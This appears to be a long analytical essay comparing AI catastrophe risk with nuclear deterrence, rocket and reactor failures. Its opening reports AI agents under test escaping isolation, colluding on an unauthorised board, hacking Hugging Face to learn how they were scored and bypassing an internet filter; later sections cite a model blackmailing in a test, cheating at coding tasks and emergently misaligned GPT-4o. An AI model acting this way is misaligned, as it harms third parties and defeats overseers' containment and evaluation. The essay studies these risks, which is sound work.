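Events in 2026 gave both sides new evidence. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

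OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. OpenAI's account, "Path to Astra", says that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had a similar problem. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August, Anthropic said it had stopped its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

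People who favour gradual release can reasonably say they predicted this. The failures were serious enough to alarm everyone, and nobody is known to have died. Outside investigators examined the attack and published their findings within about six weeks. The companies then gave up valuable training time. A civilisation that gets several warnings like this before it builds a superintelligence is in a much better position than NASA was with the Mars Observer.

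The same events support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. Isolation had been one of the main precautions, and it failed. The agents had no realistic chance of taking over the world, so the episode can't show what they would have done if they had had one.

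The repairs did not last long either. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model with even stronger hacking abilities. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

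The second failure was smaller than the first, and OpenAI's response was broader, so the company may have been learning. But two containment failures in about ten weeks suggest that it had fixed one escape route without solving the general problem. Two incidents are also too few to show a trend, and nobody publishes a rate of escapes per million agent runs comparable to aviation's accident rate.

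The 737 MAX could not carry American passengers again until a public regulator approved the repairs. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training in August, and in September it said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Several months without another incident would be good evidence that those safeguards work, unless the agents had become better at hiding what they do.

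## Living with nuclear weapons as a precedent for living with AI risk

Since 1945 a few governments have kept weapons that could kill much of humanity, and most people have got used to it. Unlike a failed rocket launch, a large nuclear war would harm countries that had no part in it. *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could cause food shortages that kill more than five billion people. If it was rational for governments to run that risk for eighty years because disarming alone looked worse, perhaps the world can live with a risk from advanced AI in the same way.

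### Choosing between two disasters

During the Cold War, people who agreed that nuclear war would be insane still drew opposite conclusions, as the philosopher Anthony Kenny describes in *The Logic of Deterrence*. Some wanted to get rid of weapons that no sane government could use, while others wanted to keep them to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate.

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka analysed a superpower's decision to keep its nuclear weapons or disarm alone as a choice between two gambles. Keeping them carries a smaller risk of a greater disaster, nuclear war, while disarming alone carries a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. Nobody can put reliable numbers on these risks, but people can at least rank them.

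Kavka thought the usual rules of rational choice handled this case badly. One rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which would mean disarming even if the chance of war were one in a billion. Another is to choose the option with the best average result, but that requires numbers nobody has. Kavka instead proposed a "disaster avoidance principle", under which people choose the option with the lower chance of any disaster. He concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible, even for someone who judges actions only by their effects on human welfare.

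Kavka's principle is reasonable only when the two disasters are of roughly similar size. Suppose that keeping the weapons carries a 10% chance of nuclear war, while disarming carries a 40% chance of domination. The principle favours keeping them. Comparing expected harm gives the same answer if nuclear war is less than four times as bad as domination. But if it is ten times as bad, keeping the weapons does two and a half times as much expected harm as giving them up. The two disasters may not be similar in size, since Eastern Europe recovered its independence after four decades of Soviet domination, whereas many of the dead in a nuclear war would be people who had no part in the quarrel.

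The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued in 1982 that unilateral nuclear disarmament had better expected consequences than deterrence. If only one side has nuclear weapons, a nuclear attack would be terrible, but much smaller than a war in which both sides fire everything they have. A defender of deterrence can reply that a one-sided attack may also be more likely, since the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war did so when nobody could retaliate in kind.

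### Estimates of the yearly risk

Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, puts the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1% a year. He reaches this figure in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* by ruling out much higher and much lower ones. A risk of 10% a year is probably too high, because when he wrote, 66 years had passed without a nuclear war since both superpowers built up large arsenals. A risk of 0.1% a year would mean that the world could probably carry on as it is for about a thousand years. He would expect about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in that time, and he doubts that all of them would end peacefully.

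The lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, put the chance of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, while Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. With one such crisis every 66 years, Bundy's figure implies a risk of about 0.015% a year from crises of this kind, and Kennedy's implies 0.5% to 0.8%.

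Later discoveries support Kennedy. The Americans who recommended invading Cuba did not know that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons, and the crews of American destroyers did not know that the submarines they were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes. According to a crew member on one submarine, the captain ordered his men to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable guess for the chance that it would have been used, since one of the two officers wanted to fire it. This method is very rough, but it's hard to see how anyone could do much better.

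Experts give somewhat lower figures. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median specialist said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The table shows these answers as yearly rates, along with earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues list.

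| Year | Who answered | Event | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Any use in combat within 50 years | 0.68% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | Any nuclear attack within 10 years | 2.2% |
| 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 0.11% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Same | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 110 experts | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 0.25% |
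| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | Same | 0.05% |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in the questions. A single bomb that killed a few thousand people would count under the 2005 question but not under the 2022 one. Even the lowest estimate, 1 in 2,000 a year, is five times the American benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core, and such damage need not kill anyone.

### What eighty quiet years can show

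Supporters of deterrence often point out that it has worked so far. For different levels of yearly risk of nuclear war, the table shows how likely eighty years without one would be, and the chance that a child who lives to 85 would see one.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of one in the child's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 45% | 57% |
| 3% | 9% | 92% |
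| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |

The record makes a risk of 10% very hard to believe, but it hardly helps to distinguish 0.1% from 1%. Someone who initially thought 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now consider 0.1% only about twice as likely as 1%.

As in the debate over particle colliders, the record is also biased, because only survivors can look back on it. The bias is fairly small for nuclear war, which would probably leave many survivors, but much larger for human extinction, including extinction caused by AI.

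Near misses provide information that a count of wars leaves out. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which the coin may land at once or teeter on its edge, as it did in 1962. He also cites Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. Before then, its tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal accident, a tyre burst, a tank ruptured and the leaking fuel caught fire. An analyst could have seen that danger in the earlier failures, even though those aircraft had all landed safely.

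But people can also take near misses as reassurance. Weiner (2023) describes a common belief that deterrence "fails safe" because leaders calm down and safeguards work. She contrasts it with political scientist Benoît Pelopidas's view that the world has been lucky. A report discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast examined 60 incidents that could have escalated to nuclear war. Since none did, the average chance of escalation per incident was probably below 5%. If it was 1%, the chance of getting through all 60 was about 55%, so the world would have needed only moderate luck. But 60 such incidents since 1945 would still mean a yearly risk of nuclear war of nearly 1%.

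In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette about once every 15 years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and was now playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, this would mean that the annual risk of nuclear war rose from about 1% to 17%. The next three years passed without a nuclear war, but even if he was right, there was a 58% chance of that.

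### How much of the risk was necessary

Even if no superpower could safely disarm alone, the risk might have been lower than it is. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that six practical policies would together halve it. Two of these are a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and a review by each state of how its weapons might go off by accident or mistake. The experts gave each only a 15% chance of adoption.

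The survey also allows a rough version of the cost test that British and American regulators apply to dangerous industries. The median expert thought that $500 million of funding would raise the chance of getting the communications network from 15% to 25%, and that the network would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter. If the risk is 5% and the catastrophe kills 10 million people, the money prevents

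0.10 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 10,000,000 = 12,500 expected deaths

or one for every $40,000. The superforecasters' more cautious answers give about $400,000. Both figures are well below the $1 million per cancer death that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisers proposed for reactors. By that standard, governments have been running a risk they could cheaply reduce, so their behaviour is poor evidence that the risk was worth taking.

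Many governments do not accept living with nuclear weapons. More than 70 countries have joined the treaty that bans them, though none of those countries has any.

### Building AI because a rival will

Hellman's estimate of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war is about the same as the yearly AI risk implied by Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. The two figures describe different events, so their similarity doesn't show that AI would merely add a second risk of a familiar size. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.25%, as the nuclear experts estimated, and we assume very pessimistically that every such war would kill five billion people, the expected toll is about 13 million deaths a year. A 1% yearly chance that AI kills everyone gives an expected toll of about 80 million.

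The more common argument is that a rival will build superintelligence anyway. An American company or official may say that if the United States stops, China will build it, perhaps with less care and certainly with different values. This argument has the same structure as Kavka's choice, with extinction in place of nuclear war. But Kavka asked whether a superpower should give up a weapon its rival already had, and nobody has superintelligence yet. The closer precedent is the decision to build the atomic bomb, when Compton and his colleagues feared a German bomb.

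Suppose two countries are racing and cutting corners on safety. There is a 20% chance of extinction, and if that doesn't happen, each country is equally likely to win. If one drops out, the other can be more careful, and the risk of extinction falls to 5%.

| Choice | Extinction | Rival dominates | You win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Drop out, and the rival slows down | 5% | 95% | 0% |
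| Both slow down by agreement | 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Under Kavka's principle, each country should race, because dropping out makes some kind of disaster certain. But racing makes extinction four times as likely, so dropping out is better on average for anyone who thinks domination by the rival would be less than about a quarter as bad as extinction. If the rival would keep racing at the same 20% risk, dropping out achieves nothing, so the case for dropping out depends on a guess about how the rival would respond.

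People who argue over whether to race or stop alone often leave out the option in the third row. It is better than racing for both countries unless domination would be at least twice as bad as extinction. After 1945 American officials proposed something similar for the bomb, the Baruch Plan, under which nations would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international body. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. A country ahead in AI would have to offer its rivals better terms than that.

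Some companies hope to win the AI race and then use their lead to make AI safe. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, found little support for this plan in nuclear history. Soviet spies obtained secrets from Los Alamos despite wartime security, and he expects AI secrets to leak at a similar rate, leaving the leader little time for safety work. In a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, races are especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. Spending on safety can raise the total risk in their model by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

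### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain such a race. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

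Suppose one state learns that a rival is close to building a superintelligence. The rival might control it and dominate the world, or lose control of it and endanger everybody. Either prospect gives the state a reason to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert interference, then through open cyberattacks, and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. A rival that expects sabotage has less reason to attempt the project. The proposal also includes measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to make the American AI industry more competitive.

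The scheme has one real advantage over nuclear deterrence, because its threat makes sense to carry out. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, but knows that, once attacked, it would have overwhelming moral reasons not to kill millions of innocent people. He argues that the nation can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out, although a perfectly rational and moral nation could not manage to form it. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Gerald Dworkin (1985) denies that the threat and the act can be judged separately. If he is right, anyone who thinks retaliation would be monstrous must also reject the threat. Wrecking a training run is far easier to justify than nuclear retaliation, and it would still do some good if the threat failed to deter.

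MAIM also applies to governments that think the danger of losing control of AI is nonsense, because it only requires them to believe that a rival will sabotage them.

Critics of the scheme doubt that states would know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence may come from a better algorithm, which satellites cannot detect. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this the scheme's observability problem. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, while one that acts early may attack an ordinary commercial data centre. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the last stage of development could go too fast for rivals to respond, so states would have to set their red lines much earlier.

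Sabotage may also achieve little, because a developer can keep copies of a model elsewhere and rebuild, so an attack might delay it by a few months. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

The balance would also be difficult to preserve. The superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, partly so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Under MAIM, data centres would have to remain vulnerable to foreign sabotage. But companies need strong security to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing their models. The proposal also calls for this security, much of which would keep out foreign spies too. In 2022, Seth Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, suggested nearly the reverse of MAIM, in which rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate against attacks on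 its essential AI infrastructure. If those threats worked, they would deter the sabotage that MAIM requires.

### Warheads and software

A nuclear warhead stays in its silo until someone decides to use it. Accidents are possible, but every near miss in 1962 involved a person who could refuse, such as the officer who talked his captain out of arming a nuclear torpedo. In an AI catastrophe caused by misalignment, the system itself would take the harmful action, perhaps after its developers had ordered it to stop. Leaders who fear war can hold back their own weapons, but their fear would not restrain an AI system they no longer controlled.

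Nuclear weapons are also easier to count. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can produce in quantity, and other governments tend to notice when one tries. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that AI has a partial equivalent, because training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips. They estimate that the United States and China together hold more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Once a model is released, however, anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Klyman and Piliero also count 51 notable AI models built by companies worldwide in 2023, and two built by governments. The Cold War superpowers did not have to persuade dozens of private owners before limiting their arsenals.

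Most countries gave up very little income when they agreed not to build nuclear weapons, because they could still have nuclear power. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run ordinary reactors on imported fuel without doing any of the work specific to making bombs. AI has no such dividing line, since the same system that helps a chemist design a drug may help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Giving up the most capable AI could therefore mean giving up medicines and economic growth.

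Supporters of the permissive argument can use the same point to argue that if it was reasonable to risk nuclear war for security alone, it should be more reasonable to run a similar risk for security, longer lives and prosperity together. This follows only if the two risks have similar probabilities and worst outcomes, and if safer AI tools could not provide most of the same benefits.

Once two nuclear powers can each survive an attack and destroy the attacker, more warheads add little, so both can agree to a limit without losing much. Klyman and Piliero include advantages that do not level off in their list of features unique to AI. If they are right, a country could always gain by secretly going a little further than an agreement allowed.

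Mutual destruction is the hardest part of the nuclear precedent to apply to AI. Each superpower refrained from attacking because the other would retaliate. If an AI accident would kill everyone, including its builder, an informed builder would have sufficient reason to stop without any threat of retaliation. But builders disagree about the risk. If two countries in a race both took it seriously, each would mainly need assurance that the other had stopped. A country that dismissed the risk would not be deterred and would carry on building.

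The two technologies also differ in how far it makes sense to reduce the danger. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* asks whether people should want to reduce the risk of nuclear war, because deterrence requires some risk that a threat will lead to war. Nuclear states therefore have a reason to leave some of the danger in place. AI developers have no such reason, because the chance of losing control of a system does not make it more useful.

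### How researchers use the comparison

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work on governing AI to see what people learn from nuclear history. She kept works that explicitly drew on a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations, but left out proposals that would only extend existing treaties to AI weapons. The 43 works fall into four groups: the early years of the atomic age, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

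The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is the most popular institutional model, but most studies that consider it also stress its limits. It has had trouble enforcing its rules, and software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Researchers in the safety group are more optimistic. They think AI regulators can borrow from agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example by requiring developers to show that risks are below limits set in advance.

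Hatz's selection rules probably favour researchers who find the comparison useful, since those who thought nuclear history useless for AI would hardly have drawn recommendations from it. Even so, none of her four groups is about whether a chance of catastrophe is worth accepting. These researchers mostly study nuclear history for ways to reduce the risk, and they can do that without thinking that governments were right to take it.

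In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that comparing AI to a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. They would rather compare AI's present effects, such as disinformation and political polarisation, to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities disrupts the climate and the harm spreads through one system after another.

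Their comparison may fit the loss of control over AI even better. A country that launched a large first strike could starve in the nuclear winter that followed, even if its enemy never fired back. This is the closest nuclear counterpart to an AI accident that kills the AI's builder. This danger was also hard to foresee, as scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the early 1980s, when the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads.

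### The record of nuclear arms control

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give a good reason to keep studying nuclear history despite these differences. They consider it the most extensive record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements when the stakes were very high. Rivals who deeply distrusted each other still limited missile defences, abolished a whole class of missiles and cut the number of warheads.

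Countries have lived with nuclear weapons partly by finding things to measure. One treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no instrument can yet detect a dangerous AI system in a way that all experts would accept. Mauricio Baker, in one of the studies Hatz reviews, is more hopeful about verification if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods early.

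The superpowers also helped each other with safety. Klyman and Piliero write that the Americans shared the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without authority. A country benefits when its enemy's weapons have good locks, and it would also benefit if a rival's AI systems stayed under control. Sharing AI safety methods may be harder, because explaining how a safeguard works could reveal how to build a more capable system. In another study Hatz reviews, Jeffrey Ding found that the more complex a nuclear safety technology was, the more trust countries needed before they could share it.

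Most of these agreements came late. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled, and first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. New START, the last treaty restricting their long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns of a more dangerous era as the United States, China and Russia upgrade their weapons. The superpowers had 17 years between Hiroshima and the Cuban crisis and got through the crisis without a war, but AI rivals who plan to negotiate only after a similar crisis are assuming that they will survive it too.

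## Whether an AI system fails in the way a rocket or reactor does

Rockets, reactors and aircraft break for physical reasons, whether or not an engineer is watching. Accident investigations, test results and failure rates all depend on this. An inspector can likewise trust a neutron reading from a missile, because the warhead doesn't change when it is measured. An AI system may be different, because its developers often can't explain why it failed, and because it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

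### A failure with a known cause and one without

The air at the launch pad was about 2°C when Challenger took off in January 1986, far colder than at any earlier Shuttle launch. When a booster ignited, the pressure inside widened the gap at each joint, and a compressed rubber ring had to spring back within a fraction of a second to keep the gap sealed. The official investigation found that a ring at 24°C springs back about five times as fast as one just below freezing. On Challenger, a cold ring let hot gas through, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch.

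Feynman showed the effect at a televised hearing by squeezing a piece of the rubber in a clamp and dropping it into iced water. When he released the clamp, the rubber stayed squashed for several seconds. NASA redesigned the joint with a third ring and heaters, and no booster joint destroyed a Shuttle on the remaining 110 flights. The cause could be found because people had designed the booster part by part. The investigators had drawings of the joint, knew what the ring was for, and could test a ring by itself.

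In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different kind of failure. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user was not told about. When they then asked it a set of selected questions on other subjects, it gave malicious or disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

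The flawed code can't be the whole cause. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class, the effect disappeared. They wrote that a full explanation was still an open problem. OpenAI researchers later found a pattern of activity inside the model that seemed to correspond to unsavoury characters. Strengthening the pattern produced bad answers, and weakening it reduced them. A small amount of training on good examples also largely repaired the model. This is progress, but it doesn't fully explain why bad code should strengthen that pattern, whereas the Challenger investigation identified both the joint that leaked and the role of the cold.

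### Designed parts and trained weights

*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023) divides a learning system into three levels. The top level is the training code, which people write. It specifies how the parts of the network connect, how to score the system's answers, and how to adjust the system after each score. The middle level is the weights, the billions of numbers that store what the system has learned. The bottom level is the activations, the temporary numbers the system computes as it applies the weights to a particular question.

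Rocket engineers specify every part of the finished machine, whereas AI developers specify only the high-level design and the data, and training sets the weights. Developers can read any weight, but they usually can't say what it contributes to the system's behaviour. Nate Soares, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), describes such systems as "grown" rather than "crafted".

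This difference removes one of the main ways engineers justify a low estimate of risk, which is to explain how each part works and what happens when it breaks. It doesn't by itself make AI more dangerous, since people bred useful dogs and brewed safe beer long before they understood genes or yeast.

### The rocket alignment problem

Yudkowsky's best-known engineering comparison is "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), a fictional dialogue published by MIRI, his research institute. It is set in a world where people have built aircraft and simple rockets without discovering calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, a researcher, worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks the pilot can point the nose at the Moon and adjust on the way.

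Alfonso's plan would fail even in perfect weather. The Moon moves at about 1 km per second, so during a three-day flight it travels about 265,000 km, or 76 times its width. He offers to aim ahead of it, but gravity would still bend the rocket's path, and he has no way to calculate by how much.

Beth's institute therefore studies the much simpler question of how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever. Alfonso finds this absurd, since nobody plans to fire astronauts from a cannon. But the answer contains most of what he is missing, and someone who can't work it out is not ready to plan a Moon landing. A falling object drops about 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over 7.9 km. So a cannonball travelling at 7.9 km per second, with no air to slow it, falls exactly as fast as the ground curves away and never lands.

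Beth puts the present chance of success at roughly zero and says her work isn't meant to raise it from 99% to 100%. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* makes the same comparison with rockets. It distinguishes alignment theory from safety engineering, which is like building a rocket that doesn't explode, and from target selection, which is like choosing a landing site. An AI company could do well at both and still not know how to make a superintelligence pursue the company's chosen goal.

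The Gemini 4 mission is a better answer to Alfonso's idea of steering along the way than the one Beth gives. In June 1965 its crew tried to approach a spent rocket stage in orbit. The pilot thrust towards it, as anyone would on Earth, and the two moved further apart, because speeding up lifts a spacecraft into a higher orbit that takes longer to complete. Being able to steer doesn't help someone who doesn't know which way to push. But another Gemini crew managed a rendezvous six months later. NASA had the theory and needed practice in using it, and a failed attempt wasted only some fuel.

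The dialogue explains what it would be like to lack a basic theory, but gives no evidence that AI developers need one. The history of machine learning somewhat weakens Beth's argument, because researchers have often made things work before anyone could explain them. Pope points out that classical learning theory predicted that very large networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new. They didn't, and the theorists had to revise their assumptions. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics was not enough to reach the Moon, since engineers had many other problems to solve.

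### A Moon rocket with everyone on board

In a blunter version of the comparison, building superintelligence is like building a Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, with all of humanity on board. The Moon takes up little of the sky, so a rocket won't reach it by default, and the people in charge should be able to show their plan for getting there.

A rocket pointed at random would almost certainly miss the Moon, which covers about one part in 200,000 of the sky, but developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. Pope argues that the minds people could build in the near future occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds, because the methods that work are similar and the training data comes mostly from human writing. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting just 40 independent quantities, although the network had nearly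 30 million weights. This suggests that training explores far fewer possibilities than the number of weights implies. The experiment doesn't show that those possibilities are safe, however, and a few thousand bad examples changed GPT-4o's character even though it had been trained on human writing.

Yudkowsky has also used rockets to explain why he doesn't expect AI to turn out less dangerous than he thinks. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that a first-time rocket builder will surely be wrong about something, but it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel. This reasoning applies less well to mistakes in a forecast than to mistakes in the machine. Someone who lists everything that might go wrong with a new project will usually include some problems that never arise, so the project turns out easier than the list suggested. Apollo's engineers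 underestimated their chances of success in this way.

### The reactor comparison

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI with a nuclear reactor. The comparison depends on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, and if *k* is above 1 it grows until something stops it.

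*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, describes how Enrico Fermi first took *k* above 1 in December 1942. His team had stacked 45,000 graphite blocks and nearly 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago, with no containment building. Arthur Compton, known for the three-in-a-million limit, did not ask the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse.

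Fermi raised *k* to 1.0006 and predicted that the radioactivity would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, and then he shut the pile down.

The growth was slow because, by a lucky fact of physics, about 0.65% of the neutrons come out seconds or even a minute after a nucleus splits. The rest come out immediately. At *k* = 1.0006 the reaction can't grow without the delayed neutrons, so their delay limits how fast it grows. If *k* rises past about 1.0065, a point engineers call prompt criticality, the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction alone. In a pile like Fermi's, the doubling time would then fall from minutes to a fraction of a second, too short for anyone to respond.

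The supplement describes the 0.65% as the gap between a useful reactor and an explosion, which is too simple. Operators of small research reactors called TRIGAs deliberately push them briefly past prompt criticality. As the fuel heats up, *k* falls and the surge stops by itself within a fraction of a second. Whether a reactor survives depends a great deal on how its parts respond to heat.

The chain reaction in Chernobyl's reactor grew stronger when its cooling water boiled. In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium. If the water boils away, the reaction weakens. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to slow the neutrons, and its water mostly absorbed them. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so each fission caused more new fissions (*k* rose), which made more heat and boiled more water.

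On the night of the Chernobyl accident, operators were preparing a test when the reactor's power fell much too low. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core and held the reaction down. To raise the power, the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods, leaving far fewer in the core than the rules required. Then they pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, and as these moved down they displaced water at the bottom of the core, which briefly increased the reaction and helped to set off the accident. Within seconds the power surged to many times its normal maximum and the reactor exploded. Soviet specialists had noticed this effect of the rods at another plant in 1983, but the Chernobyl operators did not know about it.

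The physics of a chain reaction fits one worry about AI fairly well. If AI systems do AI research, each improvement might lead to more than one further improvement of the same size, and the improvements would then multiply. Delayed neutrons roughly correspond to the slow steps that people still perform, such as checking results and building data centres. Even if these steps were a small part of the work, they could set the pace of the whole process, which could speed up sharply if AI systems took them over. The supplement also points out that every chain reaction eventually stops growing, but that it may stop only after causing a disaster.

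The comparison is weakest on predicting where danger begins, which is what the physicists did best. Below the critical point, a pile multiplies stray neutrons by 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 at *k* = 0.9 and 100 at *k* = 0.99. Fermi's team measured this multiplication as they added each layer, so they could predict quite accurately, while the pile was still small and safe, which layer would make it critical. Nobody has a measurement like this for AI, or knows whether AI is anywhere near a comparable critical point.

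Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Fermi's understanding prevented a disaster, and that inspectors and rulebooks would have achieved little without it. They acknowledge that he could have been wrong, and that he was risking Chicago rather than humanity. Their conclusion is sound, but rulebooks can help more than the Chicago story suggests. The Chernobyl operators didn't understand their reactor, and some of the rules they broke would have protected them anyway.

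### What machine learning tolerates

Pope thinks machine learning is too strange for intuitions from rocketry to apply. Swapping a rocket's fuel tank with one of its fins would destroy the rocket, but researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and it still works almost as well. They can also retrain copies of a model for different tasks, then add together the resulting changes in weights to get a model that does several of the tasks. They can even join parts of two separately trained models. Doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank and changing nothing else would be disastrous, but doubling the size of a model usually improves it.

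These are good reasons to doubt that AI is fragile in the way a rocket is, but they mostly concern whether a model still performs its tasks. A model with a harmful goal might also survive having its layers swapped, with its goal intact. Betley's experiment, published two years after Pope's essay, found that a narrow change in training could have broad and unwelcome effects on behaviour. The easy repair supports Pope, since a few hundred good examples were enough to correct the model, and Challenger's joint could not have been fixed that way.

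Pope also argues that training a model to have good values is unlike computer security, another field Yudkowsky draws lessons from. A defence that stops 99% of attacks soon stops hardly any, because attackers adapt. A training method that produces good values 99% of the time stays at 99%, because the training process contains no adversary trying to defeat it. He accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but says developers should aim not to create one. Even if he is right, a 1% failure rate would be 10,000 times the risk that a launch operator is allowed to impose on a bystander, if each failure were catastrophic.

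### Parables in place of evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book replaces arguments with parables. In the chapter meant to explain why AI would have alien goals, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and they find almost no research on real systems. All three are founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Barnett had already objected to analogies about AI in 2024.

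The book's online material lists real failures, including a model resorting to blackmail in a test, another regularly cheating at programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares see these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviour, and that such failures are rare. They may be right about the origin of the behaviour, but that is less reassuring than they suggest, because a superintelligence with the morals of a human blackmailer would still be dangerous.

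Their main objection is that the theory can explain any observation. If a model behaves badly, it has bad goals, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office means to poison everyone. Without some specific evidence of a plot, the suspicion is silly. (This is also a parable, and quite a good one.)

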